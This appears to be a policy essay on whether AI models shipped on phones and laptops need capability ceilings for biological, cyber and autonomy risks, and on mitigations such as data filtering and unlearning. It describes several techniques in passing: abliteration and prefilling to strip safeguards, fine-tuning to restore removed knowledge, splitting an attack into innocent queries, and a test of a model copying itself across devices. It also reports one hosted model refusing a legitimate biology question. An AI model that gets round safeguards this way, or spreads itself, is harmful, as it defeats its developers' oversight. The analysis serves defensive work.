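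The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos of the safety organization SaferAI, who says more bluntly that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". CFG's proposal for tiered releases implies a capability limit but doesn't specify it.

These proposals concern weights that a developer publishes. Extending them to phones and browsers is an inference that depends on the earlier conclusion that shipping a model normally amounts to releasing its weights. If that is right, no model above the green zone should ship on mass-market devices. The yellow zone's options all involve choosing who gets the weights or keeping them on a server, and a company can't do either with a model it puts on every new phone.

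### Biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all require strong safeguards for a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons to people with limited skills or resources. Anthropic first activated its protections, called ASL-3, for Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model needed them, but its policy required them unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology by August 2025.

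Hosted models have since become much better at biology. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 322 questions about practical virology, many about experiments that had gone wrong. The model scored 52%, higher than every human expert who had taken the test, although experts often answered only some of the questions.

The evidence for phone models is indirect. Google's results table for Gemma 4, the open family behind Gemini Nano 4, covers science, mathematics and coding but includes no virology test. The best available substitute is to identify which older hosted models the small models now resemble and what safeguards developers thought those older models needed.

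### How long frontier performance takes to reach a home computer

Epoch AI measured this delay in August 2025 for people with a single high-end gaming graphics card. It first worked out the largest model that would fit in the card's memory, allowing 0.54 bytes per weight (slightly more than 4 bits), 6.6 GiB for a conversation of about 8,000 tokens, and 2 GiB for other software. For a model with 40 billion weights:

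20.1 GiB (weights) + 6.6 GiB (conversation) + 2.0 GiB (other) = 28.7 GiB

Nvidia's RTX 5090 has about 29.8 GiB of memory, so Epoch set the limit for that card at 40 billion weights. The limit for the older RTX 4090 was 28 billion.

Epoch then collected the scores of the best open models below the limit and fitted one straight line to their progress over time and another to that of the best models of any size. The lines were on average 7.4 months apart on GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro (a broad test of knowledge and reasoning) and 6.3 months on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The average gap was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Epoch summarized the lag as 6 to 12 months.

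The four results aren't independent, since the index includes the first two tests. Epoch also warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer.

Epoch lists no 2026 repeat of the study among its work on open-weight models. Its May 2026 update covers open models of any size, most of which are irrelevant to a home computer. But in April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that open models with fewer than 32 billion weights, even with step-by-step reasoning turned off, matched the scores of frontier reasoning models from less than a year before. That suggests the lag hadn't grown.

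Opus 4 came out on May 22, 2025. If models that run on a gaming card lag the frontier by 6 to 12 months, one should match Opus 4 between November 2025 and May 2026. Google released Gemma 4 31B in April 2026, and the prediction was right on two tests. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the model scored 84.3% on GPQA Diamond and 85.2% on MMLU-Pro, while Epoch lists Opus 4 at 80% and 87%.

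Opus 4's old score of 55 on the Artificial Analysis index is not comparable with Gemma 4 31B's new score of 39, because the index's scale has changed. Gemma 3 27B scored 25 in Epoch's 2025 data but 10 in Artificial Analysis's April 2026 results.

A model can match Opus 4 on general tests without matching it in biology. SecureBio found that Opus 4 outscored the GPT-5.5 version on tests of molecular biology and dangerous human pathogens, counting only the questions Opus 4 answered. Opus 4 refused more than half of the molecular biology questions and more than 90% of the pathogen questions, and the ones it answered may have been easier. Even so, Opus 4 may have been unusually strong in biology for its general ability. Someone should retrain Gemma 4 31B for biology and give it the same tests.

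Models that run on phones are further behind. In the table, the lag is the time between each Gemma 4 model's release and the release of the first closed model in Epoch's data that scored at least as high on the same test.

| Gemma 4 model | Hardware | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Phone | 43.4% | 60.0% | About 25 months |
| E4B | Phone | 58.6% | 69.4% | 19 to 25 months |
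| 12B | Laptop with 16 GB of memory | 78.8% | 77.2% | 15 to 18 months |
| 31B | Gaming graphics card | 84.3% | 85.2% | 10 to 12 months |

Phones lag behind gaming cards mainly because of memory. A gaming card can use all its memory for a model with up to 40 billion weights, while a flagship phone can run a model with about 4 billion because it also needs memory for everything else. Phones also have to save battery power and avoid overheating. Designs such as Apple's, which keep most of the weights in flash storage, could shorten the lag.

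On these tests, the two phone models perform roughly as well as hosted models from 2024, such as Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic deployed under ASL-2. The laptop model does no better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that that model didn't require ASL-3. Today's phone models are therefore probably below the biological threshold, unless a developer has trained one specially. General scores no longer support that conclusion for models that need a gaming graphics card.

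If these lags hold, models that run on laptops with 16 GB of memory should have matched Opus 4's general scores between August and November 2026, and models that run on phones should do so between December 2026 and June 2027. This forecast uses one family of models and two tests, so it could easily be wrong by many months. But a phone maker that wants a ceiling on biological capability should write it now, while its own models are still well below it.

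### Cyberattack

The relevant levels are OpenAI's High threshold, for models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, and Google's critical level for cyberattacks. Wallace and colleagues placed the frontier models of August 2025 "solidly below" OpenAI's High threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra have since reached it.

The large open-weight model GLM-5.3 performed nearly as well in Anthropic's attack tests as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public as too dangerous. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 harder tasks that required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%. Claude Opus 4.6 and the previous GLM model succeeded at none of them.

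Phone models are much weaker. Gemma's E2B and E4B have ratings of 633 and 940 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, compared with 2,150 for the 31B model. A model that struggles to write a correct program is unlikely to build a reliable attack on a browser, although programming contests don't test hacking.

Laptop models deserve more caution. The 12B model's Codeforces rating is 1,659, and it scores 69% on a test of using software tools over several steps, compared with 24.5% for E2B. Microsoft built its slightly larger Aion 1.0 Plan to operate other software, so the company is training some of the skills an attacker would want. General programming scores can't show whether such a model is near the High threshold, so its developer needs to run hacking tests before shipping it.

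A capability ceiling also rules out more useful work in cybersecurity than in biology. An assistant that finds and fixes bugs in a programmer's code needs much of the knowledge it would take to exploit them, and companies have good reasons to want that assistant on a machine that never sends their code elsewhere. OpenAI's High threshold is a sensible ceiling because it concerns attacks at scale, not ordinary debugging. Shipping a model that reaches it would still let anyone with a laptop automate attacks.

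### Automated AI research

Google and Anthropic recommend security at Level 3 or 4 for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research. A phone can't provide either level, so following these recommendations would rule out deploying such models on phones.

A ceiling on AI research ability is unlikely to affect phones soon. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, Gemma's laptop model scores 5.2% without tools. AI research also requires a lot of computing power for experiments, and a company or government with that much could run a large open-weight model instead. The ceiling would matter if a developer distilled a strong research agent into a laptop model, perhaps to sell to programmers.

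### Autonomous operation

A model operates autonomously when it pursues a task over many steps without someone approving each one. The worst case is a model that copies itself to new machines and keeps running after people try to stop it. None of the thresholds described earlier specifically covers self-copying, although Anthropic has one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. A developer that wanted to set a limit for self-copying would have to define its own capability level, such as the ability to reliably spread to new devices and run on them without human help.

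An Anthropic study from October 2026 tested whether a rogue replicator would need a data center. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes how the researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran a 26-billion-weight model across them. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes. In a separate test on eight simulated Android devices, GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four of five trials. The researchers treat these results as an upper bound because they had left the devices' debugging connection without a password. They also note that nobody has built a full rogue replicator.

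Saxton's experiment shows how unreliable a very small model can be. He gave a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model control of three devices in his house, and it switched on a garage light that wasn't one of them. A model like this is more likely to fail through incompetence than to escape.

Concordia AI and Z.AI left loss of control out of their assessment of how open release changes risk, because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that particular risk. That is fair for current models, but a self-copying agent could spread between devices like ordinary malware, and more easily if the weights it needed were already on each one. For now, limiting what the shipped model may do on the device is probably more useful than setting a capability ceiling.

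### Fraud and abusive images

Small models can already cause harms far below these thresholds. For example, any model that can polish an email can also write a scam email. If a phone generated 20 words a second, it could write a 200-word message every ten seconds, or more than 8,000 a day, with no company monitoring its use. A hosted service would probably notice that pattern.

Images pose a greater risk because a single picture can do serious damage, and image generators small enough for a phone have existed for years. Concordia AI and Z.AI add that local models make fakes harder to trace. A hosted service can attach a watermark or other label to everything it produces, but people who run the model themselves can skip the label or retrain the model to stop adding it.

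A ceiling based on catastrophic harm doesn't cover any of this. Lowering it to do so would be a mistake for text, because a rule against models that can write a persuasive message would rule out nearly every useful writing assistant. It would be better to limit bulk use by apps and rely on banks, email providers and telephone companies to catch the fraud.

Image models allow a narrower rule because the dangerous ability is easier to separate from the useful one. A phone's image model can remove a stranger from the background of a photo without being able to create fake nudes of the people in it. A developer that finds its model can create such images, even if only after modest retraining, shouldn't ship it on devices.

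### Testing the model a misuser could make

A capability ceiling is only as reliable as the test for whether a model exceeds it. Testing only the finished product is not enough, because its refusals can hide the model's capabilities, as Opus 4's did on the human pathogen test.

The developer should therefore test the model after worst-case fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It should also assume that whoever does the fine-tuning is skilled. Concordia AI and Z.AI distinguish four kinds of user, from ordinary people to groups with resources comparable to a developer's, and point out that the most capable can remove a model's safeguards for the others.

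Besides fine-tuning a model, people can edit its weights directly, merge it with another model or steer its internal calculations while it runs. Concordia AI and Z.AI say current safeguards typically fail against this range of attacks. They also cite evidence that larger models have a bigger gap between their dangerous abilities with and without safeguards. Testing only the finished product would therefore be more misleading for Apple's 20-billion-weight model than for its 3-billion-weight one.

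Evaluators should also give the retrained model tools. Access to search raised Gemma 4 31B's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 19.5% to 26.5%, and the 26B model's from 8.7% to 17.2%. A small model has less room for facts than a large one, so looking them up may help it more. Someone planning an attack can use a search engine too, so a test without one would underestimate what that person could do.

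Developers already publish tests of several dangerous skills in open-weight models. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney and colleagues, 2026) covers a Meta model's hacking, chemical and biological skills, as well as its harmful tendencies. Apple, Google and Microsoft could publish the same kind of report for the models they ship on devices.

### The safety margin

Even a thorough test only measures what evaluators can get a model to do at the time. People later find better prompts, tools and training methods, or let the model work for longer. The Decoder reports on a Lyptus Research study that measured the length of hacking tasks a model could complete, based on how long a human would need. GPT-5.3 Codex completed 3.1-hour tasks with a budget of two million tokens, and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million.

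The model's weights were the same in both tests. In the same study, the task length that the best models could manage was doubling every 5.7 months, so the larger budget was worth about ten months of progress:

log2(10.5 ÷ 3.1) × 5.7 ≈ 10 months

Hosted services charge for extra tokens, but a laptop owner can leave a model running all week for the price of electricity.

A safety margin allows for such gains before the model ships. In its simplest form, the rule would be to ship only if:

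tested score + expected later gains + measurement error < threshold

In a hypothetical case, the threshold is a score of 60 on some test, and the retrained model scores 45 with tools. If the developer expects later methods to add 10 points and allows 4 more for test error, the total is 59, just low enough to ship the model on devices. If it expects a gain of 12 points, the total is 61 and the model stays on the server. The expected gain is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, but a developer can start with how much past models' scores rose in the two years after release.

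Concordia AI and Z.AI similarly recommend a lower capability threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because more people can modify an open-weight model and nobody supervises where they use it. They also recommend retesting a model whenever the developer changes its tools or the way it is released. A developer that moved a hosted model onto phones and let it control other apps would be making both changes.

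The margin can also be too wide. Society may become better at limiting the harm from a given ability, for example if companies that make DNA screen every order. A developer that didn't narrow the margin in response would keep useful models off devices for no good reason. But a developer should rely on defenses that exist when it ships the model, not on ones that governments have promised.

### If others publish such models anyway

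The objection that a capability ceiling is pointless has become much stronger since GLM-5.3 came out. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, but within about five months anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was almost as good at building attacks. Z.AI delayed publishing the model's weights so that vetted security partners could test it first, but it still published them. A phone maker might reasonably ask what its own restraint would achieve.

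Large open models and models shipped on devices reach different people. Concordia AI and Z.AI note that running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing and expertise, so the added risk is concentrated among well-resourced groups. A laptop model with the same hacking ability would remove that barrier. The public availability of GLM-5.3 is therefore a weak justification for shipping its abilities on every new computer.

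The objection is much stronger if people can already download an equally dangerous model that runs on the same hardware. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the effects of keeping weights private, calls a capability threshold a coherent trigger but "an incomplete rule". The right decision can differ between two equally capable models if only one has close substitutes.

A capability ceiling could include an exception for models that add no new danger. To use it, a developer would have to name another company's existing model that runs on the same class of device and is at least as dangerous after the same retraining, and publish the comparison. The ceiling would keep most of its value, because the first company to put a dangerous ability on phones could never use the exception. The exception's weakness is that it would reward companies for waiting until a reckless rival went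 first, but without it the ceiling would sometimes ban products without preventing any harm.

### What defenders would lose

Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Cisco has published open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

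Both could be right, since Hugging Face has expert engineers and most hospitals don't. In any case, a capability ceiling on device-shipped models would do little to limit Hugging Face or hospitals. Hugging Face chose and ran its own model, and could still do so. A hospital could buy a security service that runs on the supplier's servers or on a sealed server in its own building.

The effect on researchers is more troubling, because hosted models sometimes refuse legitimate work. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes asking several models about a laboratory method for removing human cells from patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The open-weight models all answered, and an expert scored the best two of their answers at 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. This was one question with one judge, but many biologists will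 recognize the problem.

A biological ceiling would leave those researchers more dependent on hosted models and their filters. They would still have open models, which in this test ran on rented servers rather than on a phone. Developers could reduce the burden by giving verified laboratories access with looser filters, and they should do so before telling biologists that server-side safeguards benefit everyone.

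### Whether the thresholds are precise enough

A rule that forbids shipping a model needs a clearer threshold than one that calls for more care, and current thresholds are vague. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares how developers describe the person a model might help. Amazon refers to people who aren't subject matter experts, OpenAI to novices, Anthropic to people with an undergraduate background, and Google to people with limited resources. A biology graduate with no money fits only some of these descriptions. One developer's hacking threshold, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), depends on whether an attack "could cause critical damage", which leaves a lot to the developer's judgment.

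The tests are imprecise too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that success on written or simulated tasks may not predict success in a laboratory, and that models can score well because their training data included similar questions. Epoch AI reviewed the biological tests that AI companies report and found that outsiders could clearly interpret only the benchmark results. For the other tests, companies hadn't published enough detail to show what a given score meant.

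A ceiling can still work despite these problems. A legal alcohol limit keeps many drunk drivers off the road even though it doesn't mark the exact point at which driving becomes dangerous. Imprecision matters only for models near the boundary, and the rule can put the burden of proof on the developer, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. A company that couldn't show its model was clearly below the threshold would keep the model on its own servers until it could. Today's phone models should pass easily, while a 14-billion-parameter agent might need several weeks of testing.

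The greater danger is that a company sees its results shortly before a phone launch and then chooses a convenient interpretation of terms such as "novice" or "critical damage". To make this difficult, the company should publish the tests, the passing scores and the size of the safety margin before it begins testing, and let an outside evaluator run at least some of the tests.

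## Removing dangerous capabilities before a model is shipped

A developer whose model is too close to a capability ceiling may still be able to ship something. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data, try to remove the knowledge after training, ship a less capable model, or handle difficult requests on a server. Training the model to refuse is cheaper than any of these, but someone who has the weights of a phone model could probably undo it for a few dollars. Each option should be judged by how much it still protects the public once outsiders have the weights.

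| Option | Protection left once someone else holds the weights |
|---|---|
| Filter the training data | The holder has to find the missing material and teach it to the model |
| Remove knowledge after training | Usually little, because further training brings the knowledge back |
| Ship a narrower model | The holder has to teach the model most of what a general model can do |
| Keep difficult requests on a server | The server's model stays private, but the shipped model keeps every ability it has |

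### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to keep a language model from learning about a subject by removing documents about it from the training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch. At 4 bits per weight, a model of that size takes up about 3.5 GB, which is large for a phone but fits easily on a laptop.

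The researchers tried to remove "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology that is fairly harmless in itself but close to what a weapon maker would need, such as methods for altering viruses. They didn't work with actual weapons instructions. They measured the proxy knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote for this purpose.

The filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 biology documents. About 92% of the documents in the main training stage passed without further review. A classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, then estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain the unwanted material. Because the classifier read so few documents, it used only 0.83% as much computing as training the language model did.

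O'Brien and colleagues compared a strong filter with a weaker one. The strong filter deleted every document the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with more specialized text. The weaker filter used the classifier in the final stage and deleted only 4.96% of the documents there. Every model, including an unfiltered one for comparison, was trained on 550 billion tokens.

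Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP-Bio questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side, and the filtered models scored at about chance on it. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one, although deleting so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

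To simulate misuse by someone who has the weights, they then trained the filtered models on the kind of biology the filter had removed. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one update to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. Defenses that developers add after training have usually failed within a few hundred steps.

Filtering also withstood retraining that wasn't meant to remove safeguards. Further training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the other defenses but didn't restore the missing biology knowledge in the filtered models. This is useful for a model on phones and laptops, because app developers may want to adapt it for their own features and could otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

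In absolute terms, 10,000 steps isn't much training. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which would cost around $85 at $2.50 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can cheaply run thousands more. They think good training material would be harder to get, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and training material about real weapons would take rarer expertise to assemble.

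Filtering would therefore hinder a novice much more than it would hinder a government laboratory. But if one expert retrained the model and posted the result, novices could download that version instead.

### When the dangerous information is in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and asked the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Filtering had removed facts, but the models could still use information from a passage they were given.

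Much of a device-shipped model's ordinary work is summarizing and answering questions about text that the user supplies, so a misuser could give it back the removed information by pasting in a scientific paper or connecting an extracted model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues reply that such a model may add little, since a person who can search for the answer could simply read it. This reply is convincing if one passage contains the answer, but less so if the model has to combine twenty papers and explain why an experiment failed.

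Circuit breaking, which adds a small set of weights to scramble the model's internal processing of harmful text, worked better. Models with this defense resisted answering even when the abstract contained the answer, and combining it with filtering gave the best results overall. But no tested defense withstood retraining and a supplied passage together, and someone who holds the weights can use both.

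Teaching the models false biology also failed to clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions.

These results come from multiple-choice knowledge tests of fairly weak models that had no chat training. They are good evidence that filtering beats the alternatives for this kind of knowledge, but they don't show that another developer's filtered model would be safe. Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing behavior. For example, filtering out toxic text doesn't reliably stop a model from producing it, since being abusive takes little specialized knowledge.

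### Filtering individual tokens

Removing whole documents also discards a lot of harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the closely related subject of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the researchers either left them in the text without training the model to predict them or replaced them with a blank.

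The models tested had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. The largest model trained with blanks predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. Document filtering had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The effect of filtering grew with model size, which is encouraging for phone models, since many have more than 1.8 billion weights.

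The factor of 7,000 comes from comparing models trained from scratch. Someone misusing a shipped model would start with a finished one that can already read and reason, so the factor doesn't measure how hard it would be to put the knowledge back. Rathi and Radford's retraining test is a better guide. In that test, filtering was 10 times more robust than a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

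In tests, models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, despite a common worry that a model trained without data on a subject can't learn which requests to refuse. A company could therefore filter a phone model's training data and still train the model to refuse requests about the filtered subject.

Distillation makes filtering harder. If a phone model learns partly from text that a larger model wrote, that text could reintroduce material the company deleted from its other sources, so the company would have to filter it too. O'Brien and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with similar conclusions, which distilled models on filtered data, but those models had at most 500 million weights and were tested with no more than 500 steps of retraining.

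### Removing knowledge after training

A developer may discover a dangerous ability only after training, when starting again would be expensive. *Unlearning* changes the weights of a finished model to remove its knowledge of a subject. *Tamper-resistant training* is meant to make safeguards survive later changes to the weights, for example by simulating attacks and training the model to withstand them.

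Rathi and Radford conclude from earlier work that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile retraining. This is likely because training applied at the end of a model's development mostly hides an ability rather than erasing it, so a little more training can bring it back.

Research on tamper resistance has found similar weaknesses. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) reports that defenses against malicious fine-tuning erode if the attacker keeps training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) considers attacks that involve no training. In one, *abliteration*, the attacker finds and removes the pattern in the model's internal calculations that leads to refusals. In another, *prefilling*, the attacker writes the first words of a helpful answer and lets the model continue. The paper proposes a training method that makes abliteration less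 effective, but warns that safeguards remain vulnerable if the harmful knowledge is still in the model.

The best defense is hard to identify because studies have used different attacks and different measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. A company that wants to rely on tamper resistance for a shipped model should at least publish results from a test like this, then pay outsiders to try attacks that the test doesn't include.

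Unlearning may be more useful if developers apply it to a parent model before distilling a smaller one from it. Rathi and Radford describe research in which a model distilled from such a parent performed like one trained only on harmless data. The parent may still contain the dangerous knowledge, but the new model learns from the parent's outputs, where that knowledge no longer appears. Since companies already distill many phone models, they could first apply unlearning to a copy of the parent and keep that copy on their own servers. They would still need to retrain the small model to check that nothing dangerous had come through.

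### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, before releasing it in the fall of 2026. The model has nearly 3 trillion weights, far too many for a phone or laptop, but like a company that ships a model on devices, Moonshot can't take the weights back after release.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training rewards its successes. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports Moonshot's finding that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as reinforcement learning increased. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in the general training data and to security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

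Moonshot then measured the effect on a test that uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

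The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the roughly 57-point gain over K3 that the new training would otherwise have produced. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something Moonshot kept, probably general skill at programming and working through long tasks.

Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology. An attacker who has a program's source code needs to reason about it more than to recall facts, much like the models that O'Brien and colleagues tested with the abstract provided. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines, an AI company that publishes its own open-weight models, raises the same concern about filtering in general. A capable model might work out the missing knowledge, and dangerous technical skills may be too hard to separate from ordinary ones. The company calls this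 "an open research question".

### Why a lower score may not be low enough

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company didn't aim to bring the model below a fixed level of hacking ability. According to Maier, Moonshot says the released model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

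Without the cuts, Kimi would have beaten DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. The released version doesn't beat it, so Moonshot can argue that the cuts reduce the marginal risk of its release.

A capability ceiling applies to what a model can still do, regardless of how much the developer has reduced its capabilities. If a developer considered any model scoring above 60% on this test too dangerous to ship, it could ship Kimi K3 but neither version of K3.1 Pro. A 9.5-point reduction would change the decision only if the original score were just above 60%, and the developer would then have to worry about how easily someone could reverse the reduction.

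The same base model reached 90.5% with the deleted material, so a well-equipped group that put together similar exercises might recover much of the difference. The developer should therefore do its worst-case fine-tuning, of the kind Wallace and colleagues used on gpt-oss, after removing the capability, because testing only before the removal would not show how much could be restored.

For example, suppose the threshold is 60 and a model scores 70. Filtering lowers the score to 50, but evaluators then retrain the filtered model and give it tools, which raises the score to 57. If the developer adds 10 points for better methods that people may discover later and 4 for measurement error, the total is 71, so the model should stay on the server. The score after retraining was only 13 points below the original, and the developer needed it to be more than 24 points below.

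When Moonshot announced its scores in October, nobody outside the company could check them. Moonshot released the weights on November 4, according to Raschka, so outsiders can now test the model, although they can't run Moonshot's internal test. British and American government evaluators jointly tested the older model in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and could do the same with the new one. To test a model inside a phone, the evaluators would probably need the manufacturer to give them the weights before launch.

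### Shipping a narrower model

A company can also ship a less general model. A model trained only to transcribe speech is a very poor starting point for misuse. To get its help with a weapon, someone would have to teach it to answer questions, reason about science and remember a great deal of biology, and it would be much easier to start from an open-weight chatbot. This protection remains more effective than the others once people have the weights.

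Limiting a model to a narrow task removes dangerous capabilities only if the weights themselves are limited to that task. Anyone who extracted the general model behind Chrome's proofreading tool could run it without the adapter that specializes it. Restricting the options in an app, or the requests that the operating system accepts, has the same weakness.

Replacing a general model with several narrow ones doesn't always take more storage. If a phone needed five text features and each could run on its own model of 500 million weights, the five models would take up 1.25 GB at 4 bits per weight, slightly less than one general model with 3 billion weights. But every new feature would need another model, and app developers would lose a general model to use for their own ideas. An agent like Microsoft's Aion 1.0 Plan also can't be narrow.

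For most products, a moderate version makes more sense. A company could leave specialized virology and security exercises out of training while keeping ordinary science and programming. Few customers would notice, although the Kimi results suggest the company would have to remove more material to limit hacking than to limit biology.

### Dividing requests between device and server

Apple and Google already send some requests to a local model and others to a hosted one. When Apple introduced Apple Intelligence in 2024, it said the system checks whether the device can handle a request and sends more demanding ones to larger models on Private Cloud Compute. Google uses Gemini Nano for features such as summarizing recordings on a phone, and larger hosted Gemini models for harder work. Its developer tools also let an app use the local model when the device has it and a hosted one otherwise.

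These divisions are based on speed, cost, privacy and hardware limits, not on how dangerous a request is. Summarizing a 300-page novel is harmless but takes a lot of computing, while a question about one step in growing a virus might take only a sentence to ask and a paragraph to answer.

A company could put a small classifier on the phone to detect questions about dangerous pathogens, for example, and send them to a hosted model, where the company has stronger filters. This would help with people who use the product as shipped, but not with someone who had extracted the local model.

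The division therefore protects the public only if the local model can't do the dangerous task. It could work quite well when combined with filtering. The company would ship a model with little knowledge of virology, and a biologist with a legitimate question would get the answer from the server. Thinking Machines similarly argues for hosted access as a stage before releasing weights. Customers can retrain a model on the provider's computers, while the provider monitors what they do, maintains its safeguards and can withdraw access.

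Someone could still use the two models together. The server model might refuse to plan a cyberattack but answer ten innocent-looking questions about parts of one, and the local model could combine the answers into a plan. To detect this, the server would have to keep records of requests and look for patterns across them.

Keeping such records would break Apple's privacy promise for Private Cloud Compute. That promise allows a filter that checks each request and then discards it, but not a history that would reveal a suspicious series of requests. A safety check would also send some of the most sensitive questions off the phone, including those of a patient worried about an infection. The phone could ask permission before sending such a question. If the user refused or had no connection, the local model could reply that it can't help, which would be true if the model had been properly filtered.
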